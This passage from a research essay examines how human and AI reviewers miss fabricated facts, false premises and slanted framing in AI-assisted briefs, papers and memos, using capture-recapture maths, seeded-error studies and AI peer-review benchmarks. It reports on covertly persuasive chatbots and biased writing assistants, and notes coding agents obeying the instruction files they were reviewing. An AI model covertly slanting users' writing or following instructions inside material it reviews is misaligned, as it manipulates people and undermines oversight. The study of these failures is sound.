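A total loss of 19% to 34% then works out to only about 1% to 2% per step. In practice the errors were sparse but serious, so a document might go through several edits intact and then lose something important. Python programs lost less than 1% on average over the whole test. Microsoft notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage with extra checks, which its simple set-up lacked.

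The test measures corrupted content, such as a missing expense or a wrong amount, and deliberately ignores differences of style. Someone with the original document could find these errors by comparing the two versions. In the night-bus memo, a model could move the needs of shift workers from the first paragraph to the last without losing any facts. This kind of test might not detect the change, although the memo would now seem to be about something else.

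The method also can't test the official's repeated requests for a shorter, more decisive version. No later instruction can reliably restore what the model cut, so there is no reversed version to compare with the original. Yet each such request makes the model decide again what matters most, so the framing can shift each time.

### Who failed to notice?

These studies use very different evidence for whether anybody noticed the change.

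| Study | Who could have noticed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Writers using the biased assistant | 10% noticed the imbalance when they agreed with the assistant, and 30% when they disagreed |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writers using the biased assistant | About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced" |
| Velez and colleagues | Users of the covert chatbot | They rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary one |
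| Röttger and colleagues | Writers who had both versions | They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Researchers who knew the field and compared the reviews | They noticed the opposing slants |
| Kaliutau | AI reviewers with the original text | They often approved altered passages |
| Microsoft | Hardly anyone, because the test limited human checks between steps | Software measured the lost content |

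In the autocomplete experiments, the evidence that the influence went unnoticed comes from the writers' own reports. The question they answered is also ambiguous, since someone might find a suggestion reasonable while knowing it is one-sided. Most participants in the 2026 experiments denied that the assistant had influenced them, but they had no way to know what they would have thought without it.

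At least some participants in the eight-week experiment noticed the covert persuasion. People with the covert chatbot agreed more strongly that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to 13 in every 100 people choosing the next answer up. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But the consent form had told everyone that they might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice less.

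No editor, opposing lawyer or peer reviewer examined the essays in the autocomplete experiments. Outsiders could see which side a text took. Jakesch and colleagues had 500 people label the opinion in each sentence, and when several people labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. A reviewer might object to a one-sided essay, as peer reviewers sometimes object to spin, without knowing that an assistant helped write it.

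The change from ordinary AI assistance is usually too small to recognise in a single text. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI-assisted writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on average, but the scores had a standard deviation of 24.1 points for human paragraphs and 20.5 for AI-assisted ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted paragraph would seem more confident than a randomly chosen human one only about 60% of the time. A reviewer who suspected AI whenever a text sounded unusually confident would often be wrong. The writers were better placed to notice the change because they had seen both versions, but they usually approved the AI paragraph unedited.

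## How can recorded sanctions be weighed against errors nobody detected?

Charlotin's database lists more than 2,300 court cases involving AI hallucinations, and no comparable record exists for slanted framing. But the database leaves out every error that nobody caught, so it doesn't show that courts catch most fabrications. The experiments on biased writing assistants can't give a detection rate either, because they included no review by an opposing lawyer, editor or judge.

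The number of recorded court cases depends on three things:

*recorded cases = faulty filings × detection rate × share of detected errors that a judge writes about*

Suppose judges write about every error that anyone detects. Then 2,000 recorded cases could come from 2,500 faulty filings if 80% were detected, or from 40,000 if 5% were. Trends in recorded cases are just as ambiguous. If lawyers submitted a third fewer faulty filings but judges became twice as likely to detect each one, the number of recorded cases would rise by a third.

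Judges expect advocacy to be one-sided, so courts would record almost no sanctions for slanted framing whether it was harmless or very damaging. The absence of sanctions therefore can't show that slanted framing gets past judges and harms litigants. Showing that would require evidence of how it changes decisions.

Researchers have three main ways to estimate what reviewers miss: auditing a whole collection of documents, planting known errors, and comparing the errors that different reviewers find.

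### Auditing a whole collection

An audit checks every item in a collection, or a random sample, whether or not anyone has complained. Zhao and colleagues audited references in research papers, using the years before ChatGPT as a baseline for ordinary mistakes. The method assumes that ordinary mistakes would have stayed as common without ChatGPT, and that the audit's own errors are small compared with what it measures.

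Estimates of undetected errors can be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in surveys of AI research were fabricated. When the researchers rechecked the reference lists of 50 surveys using the papers' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%. The original figure resulted from how they had extracted and classified the references.

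If 0.14% of references are fabricated, 10,000 references contain 14 fabrications. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of the real ones adds about 100 false alarms, which makes the total about eight times too high. Subtracting a baseline corrects this if the false-alarm rate is constant. But if that rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because authors start citing more blog posts, the audit will count about ten extra fabrications.

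The result also depends on what the auditor counts as an error. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. In another study they cite, changing the criteria for a hallucination cut the measured rate from 35.2% to 9.1%. People can usually agree on whether a court case exists, but would disagree much more about whether a brief is unfairly slanted.

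An audit could estimate the detection rate for fabricated citations in court. Researchers would draw a random sample of briefs, check every citation, and search the case files for objections. If 50 of 1,000 briefs contained fabricated citations, and an opponent or judge had objected in 20 of those cases, the detection rate would be 40%. Auditing premises would take far more work, because the auditor would have to research the facts and law of each case. Even then, the auditor might share the court's misunderstanding.

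### Planting known errors

In a seeded-error study, researchers know the total because they planted the errors themselves. The method can also estimate how many real errors remain. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, credit Mills with introducing this to software testing. The calculation is:

*estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found*

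Suppose researchers plant 20 errors in a program, and testers find 16 of them (80%) along with 40 real ones. Assuming that planted and real errors are equally easy to find, testers also found 80% of the real errors, so the program had 50 and ten remain. But if testers found only half of the real errors, the program had 80 and 40 remain. Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted errors are much easier to find because it is hard to make them resemble natural ones.

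Liu and colleagues could create a non-existent citation by changing a volume or page number, but they found misrepresented holdings the hardest type of error to create artificially. They therefore added 300 AI-written descriptions of court decisions and checked each one by hand.

Omissions are difficult to plant because a document can state the same fact more than once. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their medical notes appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. Experiments that use only complete removals may therefore test an unusual kind of omission.

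The original documents may also contain errors. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If researchers don't correct such errors first, they may count a reviewer's valid objection as a false alarm.

Planted errors are often more common than real ones, which could make reviewers more alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Planting errors less often would be more realistic but would require more reviewers.

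Despite these problems, seeding is the most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch false premises and slanted framing, because nobody has to find naturally occurring examples first.

### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same calculation for proofreaders in 1976. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults inspectors missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

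Suppose a judge finds 60 errors in a set of briefs. Opposing counsel, working separately, finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. Counsel found half of the judge's 60 errors. If counsel also found half of all the errors, the total must be 100:

*estimated total = judge's errors × counsel's errors ÷ shared errors = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100*

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so both missed 20. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives a formula for the missed errors alone:

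*errors missed by both = (60 − 30) × (50 − 30) ÷ 30 = 20*

The judge's detection rate is therefore about 60%, counsel's is 50%, and their combined rate is 80%.

The number of shared errors depends partly on chance. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compares two automated searches using a slightly adjusted version of the formula that provides a margin of error. In this example, that version gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 115 total errors, so the judge and counsel could have missed about 4 to 35.

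Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that Pólya's estimate of the number of errors in a text is usually close when the text contains enough of them. For two proofreaders with detection rates of 60% and 50%, the proof guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true number, 95% of the time, only if there are about 100,000 errors. This bound is very conservative, and a few hundred errors would probably be enough in practice.

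All of this assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every error is equally easy to find, and that everything they flag is an error. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Judge finds | Counsel finds | Both find | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| There are 100 more errors, which each reviewer finds only 10% of the time | 70 | 60 | 31 | 135 | 200 |
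| There are 100 more errors, which neither reviewer ever flags | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| Counsel tells the judge about every error on counsel's list | 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Ten of counsel's objections are mistaken | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 80 |

When the judge and counsel miss the same kinds of errors, the estimate is too low. Their lists of errors consist mostly of the same easy ones, so the lists overlap more than they should and the reviewers seem more thorough than they are. This can happen even if they never communicate. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two lists become dependent if some items are harder to catch for both, and that this effect is usually impossible to separate from direct influence between the lists. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a proofreading model can be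 extremely misleading if it ignores differences in how hard errors are to catch.

Errors that neither reviewer would ever flag don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would still be 100 even if there were 1,000 of them. If judges and opposing lawyers never question a false premise they both believe, comparing their lists can't show how often that error occurs.

A judge normally reads the opponent's objections. If the judge's list then includes every error the opponent found, the formula gives an estimate of zero undetected errors. Software researchers have avoided this problem by having inspectors search separately before they meet.

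Mistaken objections push the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in wildlife studies, where a misread DNA sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. Opposing lawyers have a reason to object to as much as possible, so somebody neutral would have to confirm each error before counting it.

One way to correct for a shared blind spot is to estimate easy and hard errors separately. For the hard errors in the table's second row, the judge and counsel would each find ten, with one in common, giving the correct estimate of 100. But that estimate depends on a single shared error. If they had two in common, the estimate would be 50, and if they had none, the formula would divide by zero.

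A better solution is to have one reviewer who finds hard errors as often as easy ones, which removes the bias even if the other reviewer misses more of the hard ones. If counsel found half of each kind, the estimate would be 70 × 100 ÷ 35 = 200, the correct total. An auditor could come close to this by choosing half of the claims in a brief at random and researching each one thoroughly, including those that look like background.

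Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on software requirements documents whose defects were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. A court case may have only one judge and one opponent, and a journal usually has two or three reviewers, so the estimate in either setting is probably best treated as a minimum, as long as somebody has removed the mistaken objections.

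### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

The closest thing to a direct test of the common claim is a seeded-error study from medicine by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the method. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites received 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

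- a typo in the name of a medication;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft attributed to a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only one doctor corrected all four errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

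The medication and vaccination errors are inaccuracies that a doctor could check against a reference. In the other two cases, the replies omitted an urgent warning. Fox and colleagues report that doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

This is fairly strong evidence that reviewers don't reliably catch checkable errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the typo, even though looking up a medication's name takes seconds. The evidence that omissions are no harder to catch is weaker, because there were only two errors of each kind and the result may depend on which ones the researchers chose. The sample was also small. If five of 20 doctors catch an error, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

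The similar rates may also reflect how rarely the doctors read the drafts closely. If doctors studied a third of the drafts and skimmed the rest, they might catch about a third of both kinds of error, even if omissions were somewhat harder to notice when reading carefully. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts had no errors.

These omissions were easier to find than many in legal or scientific work, because the patient's message described the symptoms and the doctors had the training to recognise them. A judge reading a brief that leaves out an important precedent may see nothing in it to suggest that a case is missing.

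None of the four errors involved slanted framing, but the reply about the child resembles premise acceptance, because it relied on the mistaken assumption that the child had a stomach virus. Only five doctors flagged it, although the signs of ketoacidosis were typical.

Doctors in other studies caught more omissions. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of them, and another in which 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the places with missing words. The second task was easier because the remaining text could reveal the gap. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which AI reviewers were six to seven times as likely to catch items that researchers had added to an answer key as items they had removed. The common claim may therefore describe AI reviewers better than human ones, at least for omissions.

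### Comparing the harm

The doctors missed the typo and the child's ketoacidosis at similar rates, but the two errors are not equally serious. A pharmacist would probably notice a misspelt medication, while a child with untreated ketoacidosis could die. Williams points out that risk analysts consider how often a failure happens, how severe it is, and how likely somebody is to catch it in time. In simplified form:

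*harm from missed errors = number of errors × share missed × average harm of a missed error*

The table gives hypothetical figures for 1,000 briefs.

| | Fabricated citations | False premises |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the briefs | 100 | 30 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 40% | 90% |
| Missed errors | 40 | 27 |

In this example, reviewers catch a much larger share of the fabricated citations than of the false premises, but they still miss more citations than premises. If a missed premise does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a missed citation, the missed premises do more harm in total.

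The ratio of recorded sanctions to undetected errors is unknown. The sides with false citations in *LNU* and *Leiske* still won, which suggests that some fabrications don't change the result, though they waste the court's time and the other side's money. A whole argument often depends on one premise, but the judge may reject the argument for another reason. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented sources the type of citation error most likely to distort legal outcomes, but they did not measure outcomes.

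Researchers could ask experts to rate how serious each error is, as long as the experts have clear criteria. Fox and colleagues had AI models rate the importance of medical facts. Two models without written criteria agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A different pair with written criteria scored 0.66. For a legal brief, the criteria might include whether correcting the error would change who wins.

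The harm from a persuasive bias may be spread over many documents. A fabricated citation usually affects one case, but a model that leans towards private contractors could slightly shift thousands of memos in the same direction. The persuasion experiments measured shifts in people's opinions, so they can't show how many councils would have decided differently.

### An experiment that could settle the question

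Researchers could test the common claim by planting fabricated facts, false premises and slanted framing in the same documents and sending them through real review. Nobody appears to have done this. A good version might work as follows:

1. Specialists choose a set of briefs, manuscripts or memos and correct the errors they already contain.
2. Researchers make five versions of each document: one without planted errors, one with a fabricated fact, one with a false premise, one with slanted framing, and one with all three. All the planted errors support the same conclusion.
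3. Other specialists rate how much each error would affect a reader's decision, so that the researchers can compare errors of similar importance. For the slanted version, fact-checkers also confirm that every sentence is accurate.
4. Reviewers receive one version of a document at random, along with their ordinary work. They have their usual instructions and deadlines, and most of the documents they read contain no planted errors.
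5. People who don't know which version a reviewer saw record what the reviewer objected to, and whether the error remained in the final text.

The versions without planted errors would measure false alarms, as the control questions do in false-premise benchmarks. Fox and colleagues found that one AI method flagged 98.7% of the complete notes when it was set to flag any note that seemed to be missing a fact.

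Giving reviewers some documents with one error and others with all three would show whether one error affects the detection of the others. A reviewer who finds a fabricated fact might become suspicious and examine the premise, or might recommend rejection and stop reading.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the study of 20 doctors. Researchers would need about 290 reviews for each kind of error to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 30% from one of 20%. That is feasible, since the BMJ trial recruited 607 reviewers.

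Half of the reviewers could be told explicitly to look for false premises and slanted framing. If they caught many more of these errors than the other half, reviewers' usual instructions would be part of the problem. If they didn't, the errors would probably be hard to find even for reviewers who look for them.

Journals could run this experiment if editors agreed to stop the planted papers before publication and reviewers consented in advance to occasional tests. Software teams could plant a mistaken bug report and block the resulting change before release. The experiment would be harder to run in courts, because a lawyer who deliberately filed a fabricated citation would break the rules and might harm a client. The best substitute may be a mock appeal with practising lawyers and retired judges. The opposing lawyers should earn a bonus for winning, since opponents review well in large part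 because they have something to gain.

The common claim would be supported if reviewers caught fabricated facts much more often than equally harmful errors in premises and framing. If they caught all three at similarly low rates, as the doctors did with inaccuracies and omissions, the bigger problem would be that reviewers don't read closely enough to catch errors of any kind.

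## Which changes to review reach premises and framing?

Researchers have tried to improve review by adding an AI reviewer or software that checks premises one at a time, and by giving human reviewers new instructions or extra records. None of their tests compared fabricated facts, false premises and slanted framing in the same documents. Most of the trials with human reviewers took place before ChatGPT, so they are only indirect evidence of what would help with AI-assisted work.

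### How good are AI reviewers?

An AI reviewer could help because it has time to read a paper's code and supplementary files, which unpaid reviewers often skip. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had AI reviewers read all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each one was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The table shows the average results per paper.

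| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but its correct points were more often important. The other two models' small leads over the top-rated human in the last column could be due to chance.

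These percentages are shares of the points each reviewer made. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, so they had to choose their best ones, while the humans had no limit. In total, 544 of the top-rated humans' points received full marks, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. An editor who wants a short list with little padding might prefer GPT-5.2, but one who wants to know about as many serious flaws as possible would still need the human.

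About 26% of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review of the paper. Of these, 82% were correct, though they were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the points humans also raised.

The scientists praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics, reading code and noticing when parts of a paper contradicted each other. They most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep those details internally and that nobody expects them in the paper.

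AI reviewers also introduced false premises of their own by objecting that information was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper described how the researchers had corrected for it.

Kim and colleagues did not count how many criticisms concerned a paper's premises or framing. Their results show that AI reviewers can make valuable criticisms, but a reviewer could have scored well in this study without questioning a premise.

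### What does a second AI reviewer add?

Journals use several reviewers partly because different people notice different problems. Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers overlap by pairing every point from one reviewer with every point from another reviewer of the same paper. They estimated that both points made the same criticism of the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two humans.

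An overlap of 21% is about what two reviewers would get if they each made the same five points, because only five of the 25 possible pairs, or 20%, would match. But the measure exaggerates the contrast with humans, because the human reviews had about twice as many points, and longer lists produce more pairs that don't match.

The effect of the overlap is easier to see in how many human criticisms the AI reviewers also made. One AI reviewer made about 27% of them. If three AI reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of making any given criticism, the share that at least one of them made would be:

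*combined share = 1 − (1 − 0.27)³ ≈ 61%*

If the reviewers always made the same points, their combined share would stay at 27%, but it was 46%. Part of the shortfall from 61% would occur even with very different reviewers, because some problems are easier to notice than others.

As in court, models that share a mistaken belief may all accept a false premise, and their agreement can look like confirmation. A better use of AI is a single reviewer alongside humans. An AI reviewer and a human matched on only about 5% of pairs, not much more than two humans did.

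### What do AI reviewers miss?

In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 projects in which graduate students fitted statistical models to data such as COVID-19 cases. About five other students had already reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments.

The model found technical errors that people had missed. Some programs ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing, for example by testing a statistical model on simulated data instead of real data.

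Lee and colleagues gave the model four different sets of instructions, and with all four it missed 271 of the points that people raised. Of these, 156 (58%) concerned the argument or the interpretation of the results, such as whether the conclusions followed from the evidence or whether the type of model suited the question. People also used knowledge of the subject, for example to question how a dataset's compilers had decided whether an election was "free and fair".

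The instructions affected what the model looked for. With a checklist and notes from the course, it flagged about 13 of 16 projects from one term because the students had not compared their model with simpler ones. Without them, it never raised this as a major point. But with the extra guidance, the average share of points raised by humans that the model also found rose only from 32% to 36%, which could be due to chance. A checklist can cover premises that often cause problems in a field, but it can't list a mistake specific to one project.

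AI agents also decided which human and AI points matched. When the researchers checked a sample, 75% of the matches were clearly correct and 7% were wrong.

Results were much worse for agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a software project. These files are ordinary prose, and no compiler or test can check whether an instruction is wise. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised about changes to such files. They had three coding agents review the same changes with access to the whole project. Each agent raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns, and the three together raised 6.9%.

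Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents are better at concerns they can verify, where the best results were 5% to 7%, than at judging whether an instruction is warranted, where the best result was 2.2%. This would support the common claim about review. But the detailed results are less tidy:

| What people objected to | Number of concerns | Most that any one agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date content | 69 | 5 (7%) |
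| A command, path or link that wouldn't work | 134 | 9 (7%) |
| A factual error | 199 | 10 (5%) |
| An instruction that shouldn't exist at all | 98 | 5 (5%) |
| Something missing | 648 | 27 (4%) |
| Content too trivial to be useful | 146 | 1 (1%) |
| A reference to something that never existed in the project | 38 | 0 |

The 2.2% figure combines four kinds of concern, including whether an instruction was in the right file and whether it was too trivial to include. Two agents did about as well on the narrower question of whether an instruction should exist as they did on factual errors. None of the agents caught any of the references to non-existent files, commands or practices, although they could have searched the project. The counts are small, but they don't show a clear divide between checkable errors and matters of judgement.

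Some of the low scores probably reflect the task. An agent received credit only if its review contained a passage raising the same concern as the human reviewer. Most changes to instruction files also come with other changes, which may have taken up the agents' attention. One of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, wrote fewer than 600 characters in about a third of its reviews. In a test on ordinary code that Yang and colleagues cite, individual tools found 20% to 32% of human concerns.

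Coding agents may also have trouble reviewing these files because they load them as their own instructions. Yang and colleagues sometimes saw an agent obey the rules it was supposed to review, which is an extreme form of accepting the author's premise.

Fox and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers often miss omissions in medical notes, tried several standard remedies, including rewording the prompt, having the reviewer vote several times, and using software to search for a better prompt. Most of these changed how readily the reviewer objected without making it much better at telling flawed notes from sound ones. Checking the note fact by fact was the exception, but even this usually failed when the note mentioned the missing fact in another section. A note might leave out an examination finding, for example, but refer to it when explaining the diagnosis.

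All four studies found that AI reviewers miss many problems. Kim and colleagues' headline result is more favourable mainly because it measures the quality of the points the AI made, while the other three concentrate on what the AI missed. Kim and colleagues also found that one AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that human reviewers made, close to the 32% to 36% in the student projects.

Early evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. Kim and colleagues built an automated benchmark from the best human criticisms in their study. Claude Opus 4.7 found 39.0% of these, barely more than Opus 4.5, which found 38.4%. Allowing more points helped GPT-5.4, which found 27% of the criticisms when it could make five points and 42% when it could make 15.

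### Can software check premises one at a time?

Splitting a text into separate claims forces a reviewer to look at each one. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, built a tool that does this for peer reviewers' comments, to find those that misdescribe the paper. In one real example, a reviewer objected that other researchers couldn't reproduce a method because the authors had tested it only on Gopher, a model that did not seem to be public. In fact, the paper also reported results with a public model. The tool works in four steps:

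1. A language model rewrites the comment as up to six explicit premises, such as "The authors tested only Gopher". It doesn't see the paper.
2. A decision model, a cheaper kind of AI that returns only a probability, judges whether the paper can settle each premise or whether the answer depends on general knowledge.
3. The decision model reads the paper and estimates the probability that each premise is true.
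4. The comment gets the score of its weakest premise.

In the last step, the tool scores each comment by its least probable premise, because one false premise can invalidate an objection. If a comment's three premises have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 4%, the comment scores 4%. An average would be 63%, which could hide the doubtful premise.

Song and colleagues tested the tool on 9,267 comments about 217 papers. Given one mistaken comment and one sound one, it rated the mistaken one more doubtful 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did about as well by reading the paper and judging each comment as a whole, but cost about twice as much.

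The tool isn't accurate enough to use without human checks. Only 4.8% of the comments on language-technology papers were mistaken. Among the 5% that the tool rated most suspicious, about 10% to 14% were mistaken, two to three times the rate in a random selection. A person would have to check roughly seven to ten of these comments to find one mistake. Each check should be fairly quick, because the tool shows which premise it flagged.

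The rewriting step can introduce errors too. In a sample of false alarms on language-technology reviews, 58% arose because the model had added to, changed or blurred what the reviewer said.

PremiseCheck treats the paper as the authority on its own contents, so it doesn't test the paper's premises. To use it on the night-bus memo, someone would have to supply other records, such as police figures that could settle whether crime had risen faster near the stops. Without them, the tool would have to rely on a model's general knowledge, and models that check premises this way often reject true ones, as the tests on cancer questions showed.

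The tool also covers only factual premises. Song and colleagues excluded errors of judgement, such as treating a trivial concern as important. When they tried labels that included such errors, PremiseCheck did worse than GPT-5.5. A tool like this would pass the night-bus memo if every sentence in it were true, even though the memo had stopped being about shift workers.

A list of premises might still help human reviewers, but nobody appears to have tested this on AI-assisted documents.

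### Does it help to tell reviewers what to look for?

Reviewers at PCORI, the health research funder, objected to spin in most of the reports they read, but we can't tell from that result how much their instructions helped. Randomised trials are better suited to that question. In 2021, Ghannad, Yang and colleagues published a randomised trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the conclusions of abstracts. The intervention had no significant effect.

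Reminding reviewers to look for missing information has also shown no clear benefit. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials with medical journals. In the first, reviewers of about half of the manuscripts received an email that listed ten important items often left out of clinical trial reports and asked them to check for each item and request any that were missing. The published articles adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they hadn't. In the second trial, which covered plans for clinical trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Chance could explain both differences.

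Speich and colleagues measured only the published articles. Reviewers may have asked for more information that the authors then failed to add.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations, while giving reviewers checklists did not improve them. The 0.58 estimate comes from two trials with about 100 manuscripts in total. The scores measured how clearly and completely the manuscripts described the research, so they can't show whether the statisticians corrected any false premises.

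Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested people who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After online training, 119 junior researchers each spent up to half an hour checking one manuscript, using a tool that specified exactly what to look for. They caught 86% of the cases in which authors had left out important information, while the journals' usual reviewers caught 20%.

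The junior researchers also checked whether the authors had changed the trial's primary outcome, the main result they planned to measure. For example, researchers might plan to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks, find that it doesn't, and write an article about its effect on blood pressure. Every sentence could be accurate, but the article wouldn't answer the trial's original question. This resembles framing drift, except that a public register records the original question. The junior researchers compared the articles with the register and found 61% of the changes, while the usual reviewers found 11%.

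They also raised more false alarms. Suppose that 30 out of 100 manuscripts have a changed outcome. At the rates in the study, the results would be:

| | Junior researchers with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Changed outcomes found (out of 30) | 18 | 3 |
| Sound manuscripts wrongly flagged (out of 70) | 16 | 1 |

An editor would have to recheck 34 manuscripts to find the 18 with a real problem, but checking a public register doesn't take long. The comparison was not randomised, and the usual reviewers had many other things to consider. The approach may have worked because each junior researcher had only a few narrow questions to answer.

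All of these studies used manuscripts from before ChatGPT, so none tested AI-assisted work. They also cover problems that someone can define in advance. After a short course, a reviewer can compare an article with a trial register, but they need to know the subject to question whether the trial was worth running.

### Would it help to see the original question?

The register in the last example contains an earlier version of the research question. Reviewers of AI-assisted work could see a similar record if authors handed over their prompts and chat logs. The logs for the night-bus memo would show that the official asked about the safety of shift workers, never asked whether to close the service, and supplied the claim about crime. In the English case about a mother's statement to the court, the police officer's prompt made the intended slant obvious.

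Nobody appears to have tested whether logs improve review. In the nearest equivalent, a trial by Jones, Adams and colleagues (*Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*), thirteen medical journals gave reviewers information from the public register. This had no clear effect on discrepancies between the planned and published outcomes. Together with the junior researchers' success, this suggests that a record is not enough unless somebody is assigned to compare it with the finished text.

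Logs would be harder to use than a register. They can be very long, and writers may use several tools or leave out an embarrassing conversation. A lawyer's prompts may contain confidential information about a client. Attaching only the original request might be more practical, and a reviewer could still compare it with the question the text answers. This would expose many cases of framing drift, but it wouldn't reveal a persuasive bias that affects the first draft.

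Scientists can also submit a registered report, in which reviewers assess the research question and planned methods before the researchers collect or analyse the data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow it. Reviewers later compare the finished article with the plan.

Peer review of a study's plan before the study is run reaches premises more directly than ordinary peer review does. The reviewers have no results to distract them, and the researchers can still change a bad question easily. It also limits how far the framing can drift, because the journal has the original question on file. A requirements review does something similar for software before anyone writes the code.

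Registered reports delay the start of a project and suit planned experiments better than exploratory work. Reviewers who share the researchers' mistaken premise will approve it, and a model may have helped write the plan they review. No one appears to have trialed registered reports for AI-assisted research. They would be hard to adapt to a legal brief with a filing deadline, but a city council could approve the question an important memo will address before an official asks a model to write it.

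### Would a second analysis or a draft label help?

A second analyst who works from the original records without seeing the first analysis has no draft to defer to. Comparing the two analyses could expose omissions and slant that a reader of only one would not suspect. Researchers noticed opposing slants when they compared two literature reviews, one based on a model's choice of papers and the other on their own choice.

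Researchers who study spin routinely have two people work independently. *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* used two people who extracted the data without seeing each other's answers. The reviews of Nature-family papers also suggest that a second person would add a lot, since one human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points another had made about the same paper.

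The second analyst needs a neutral question. An analyst asked how to make the night bus safer "now that it has pushed up crime" may accept the same premise as the first. A better question is what has happened to crime near the stops and elsewhere. It would also be better to use different models for the two analyses.

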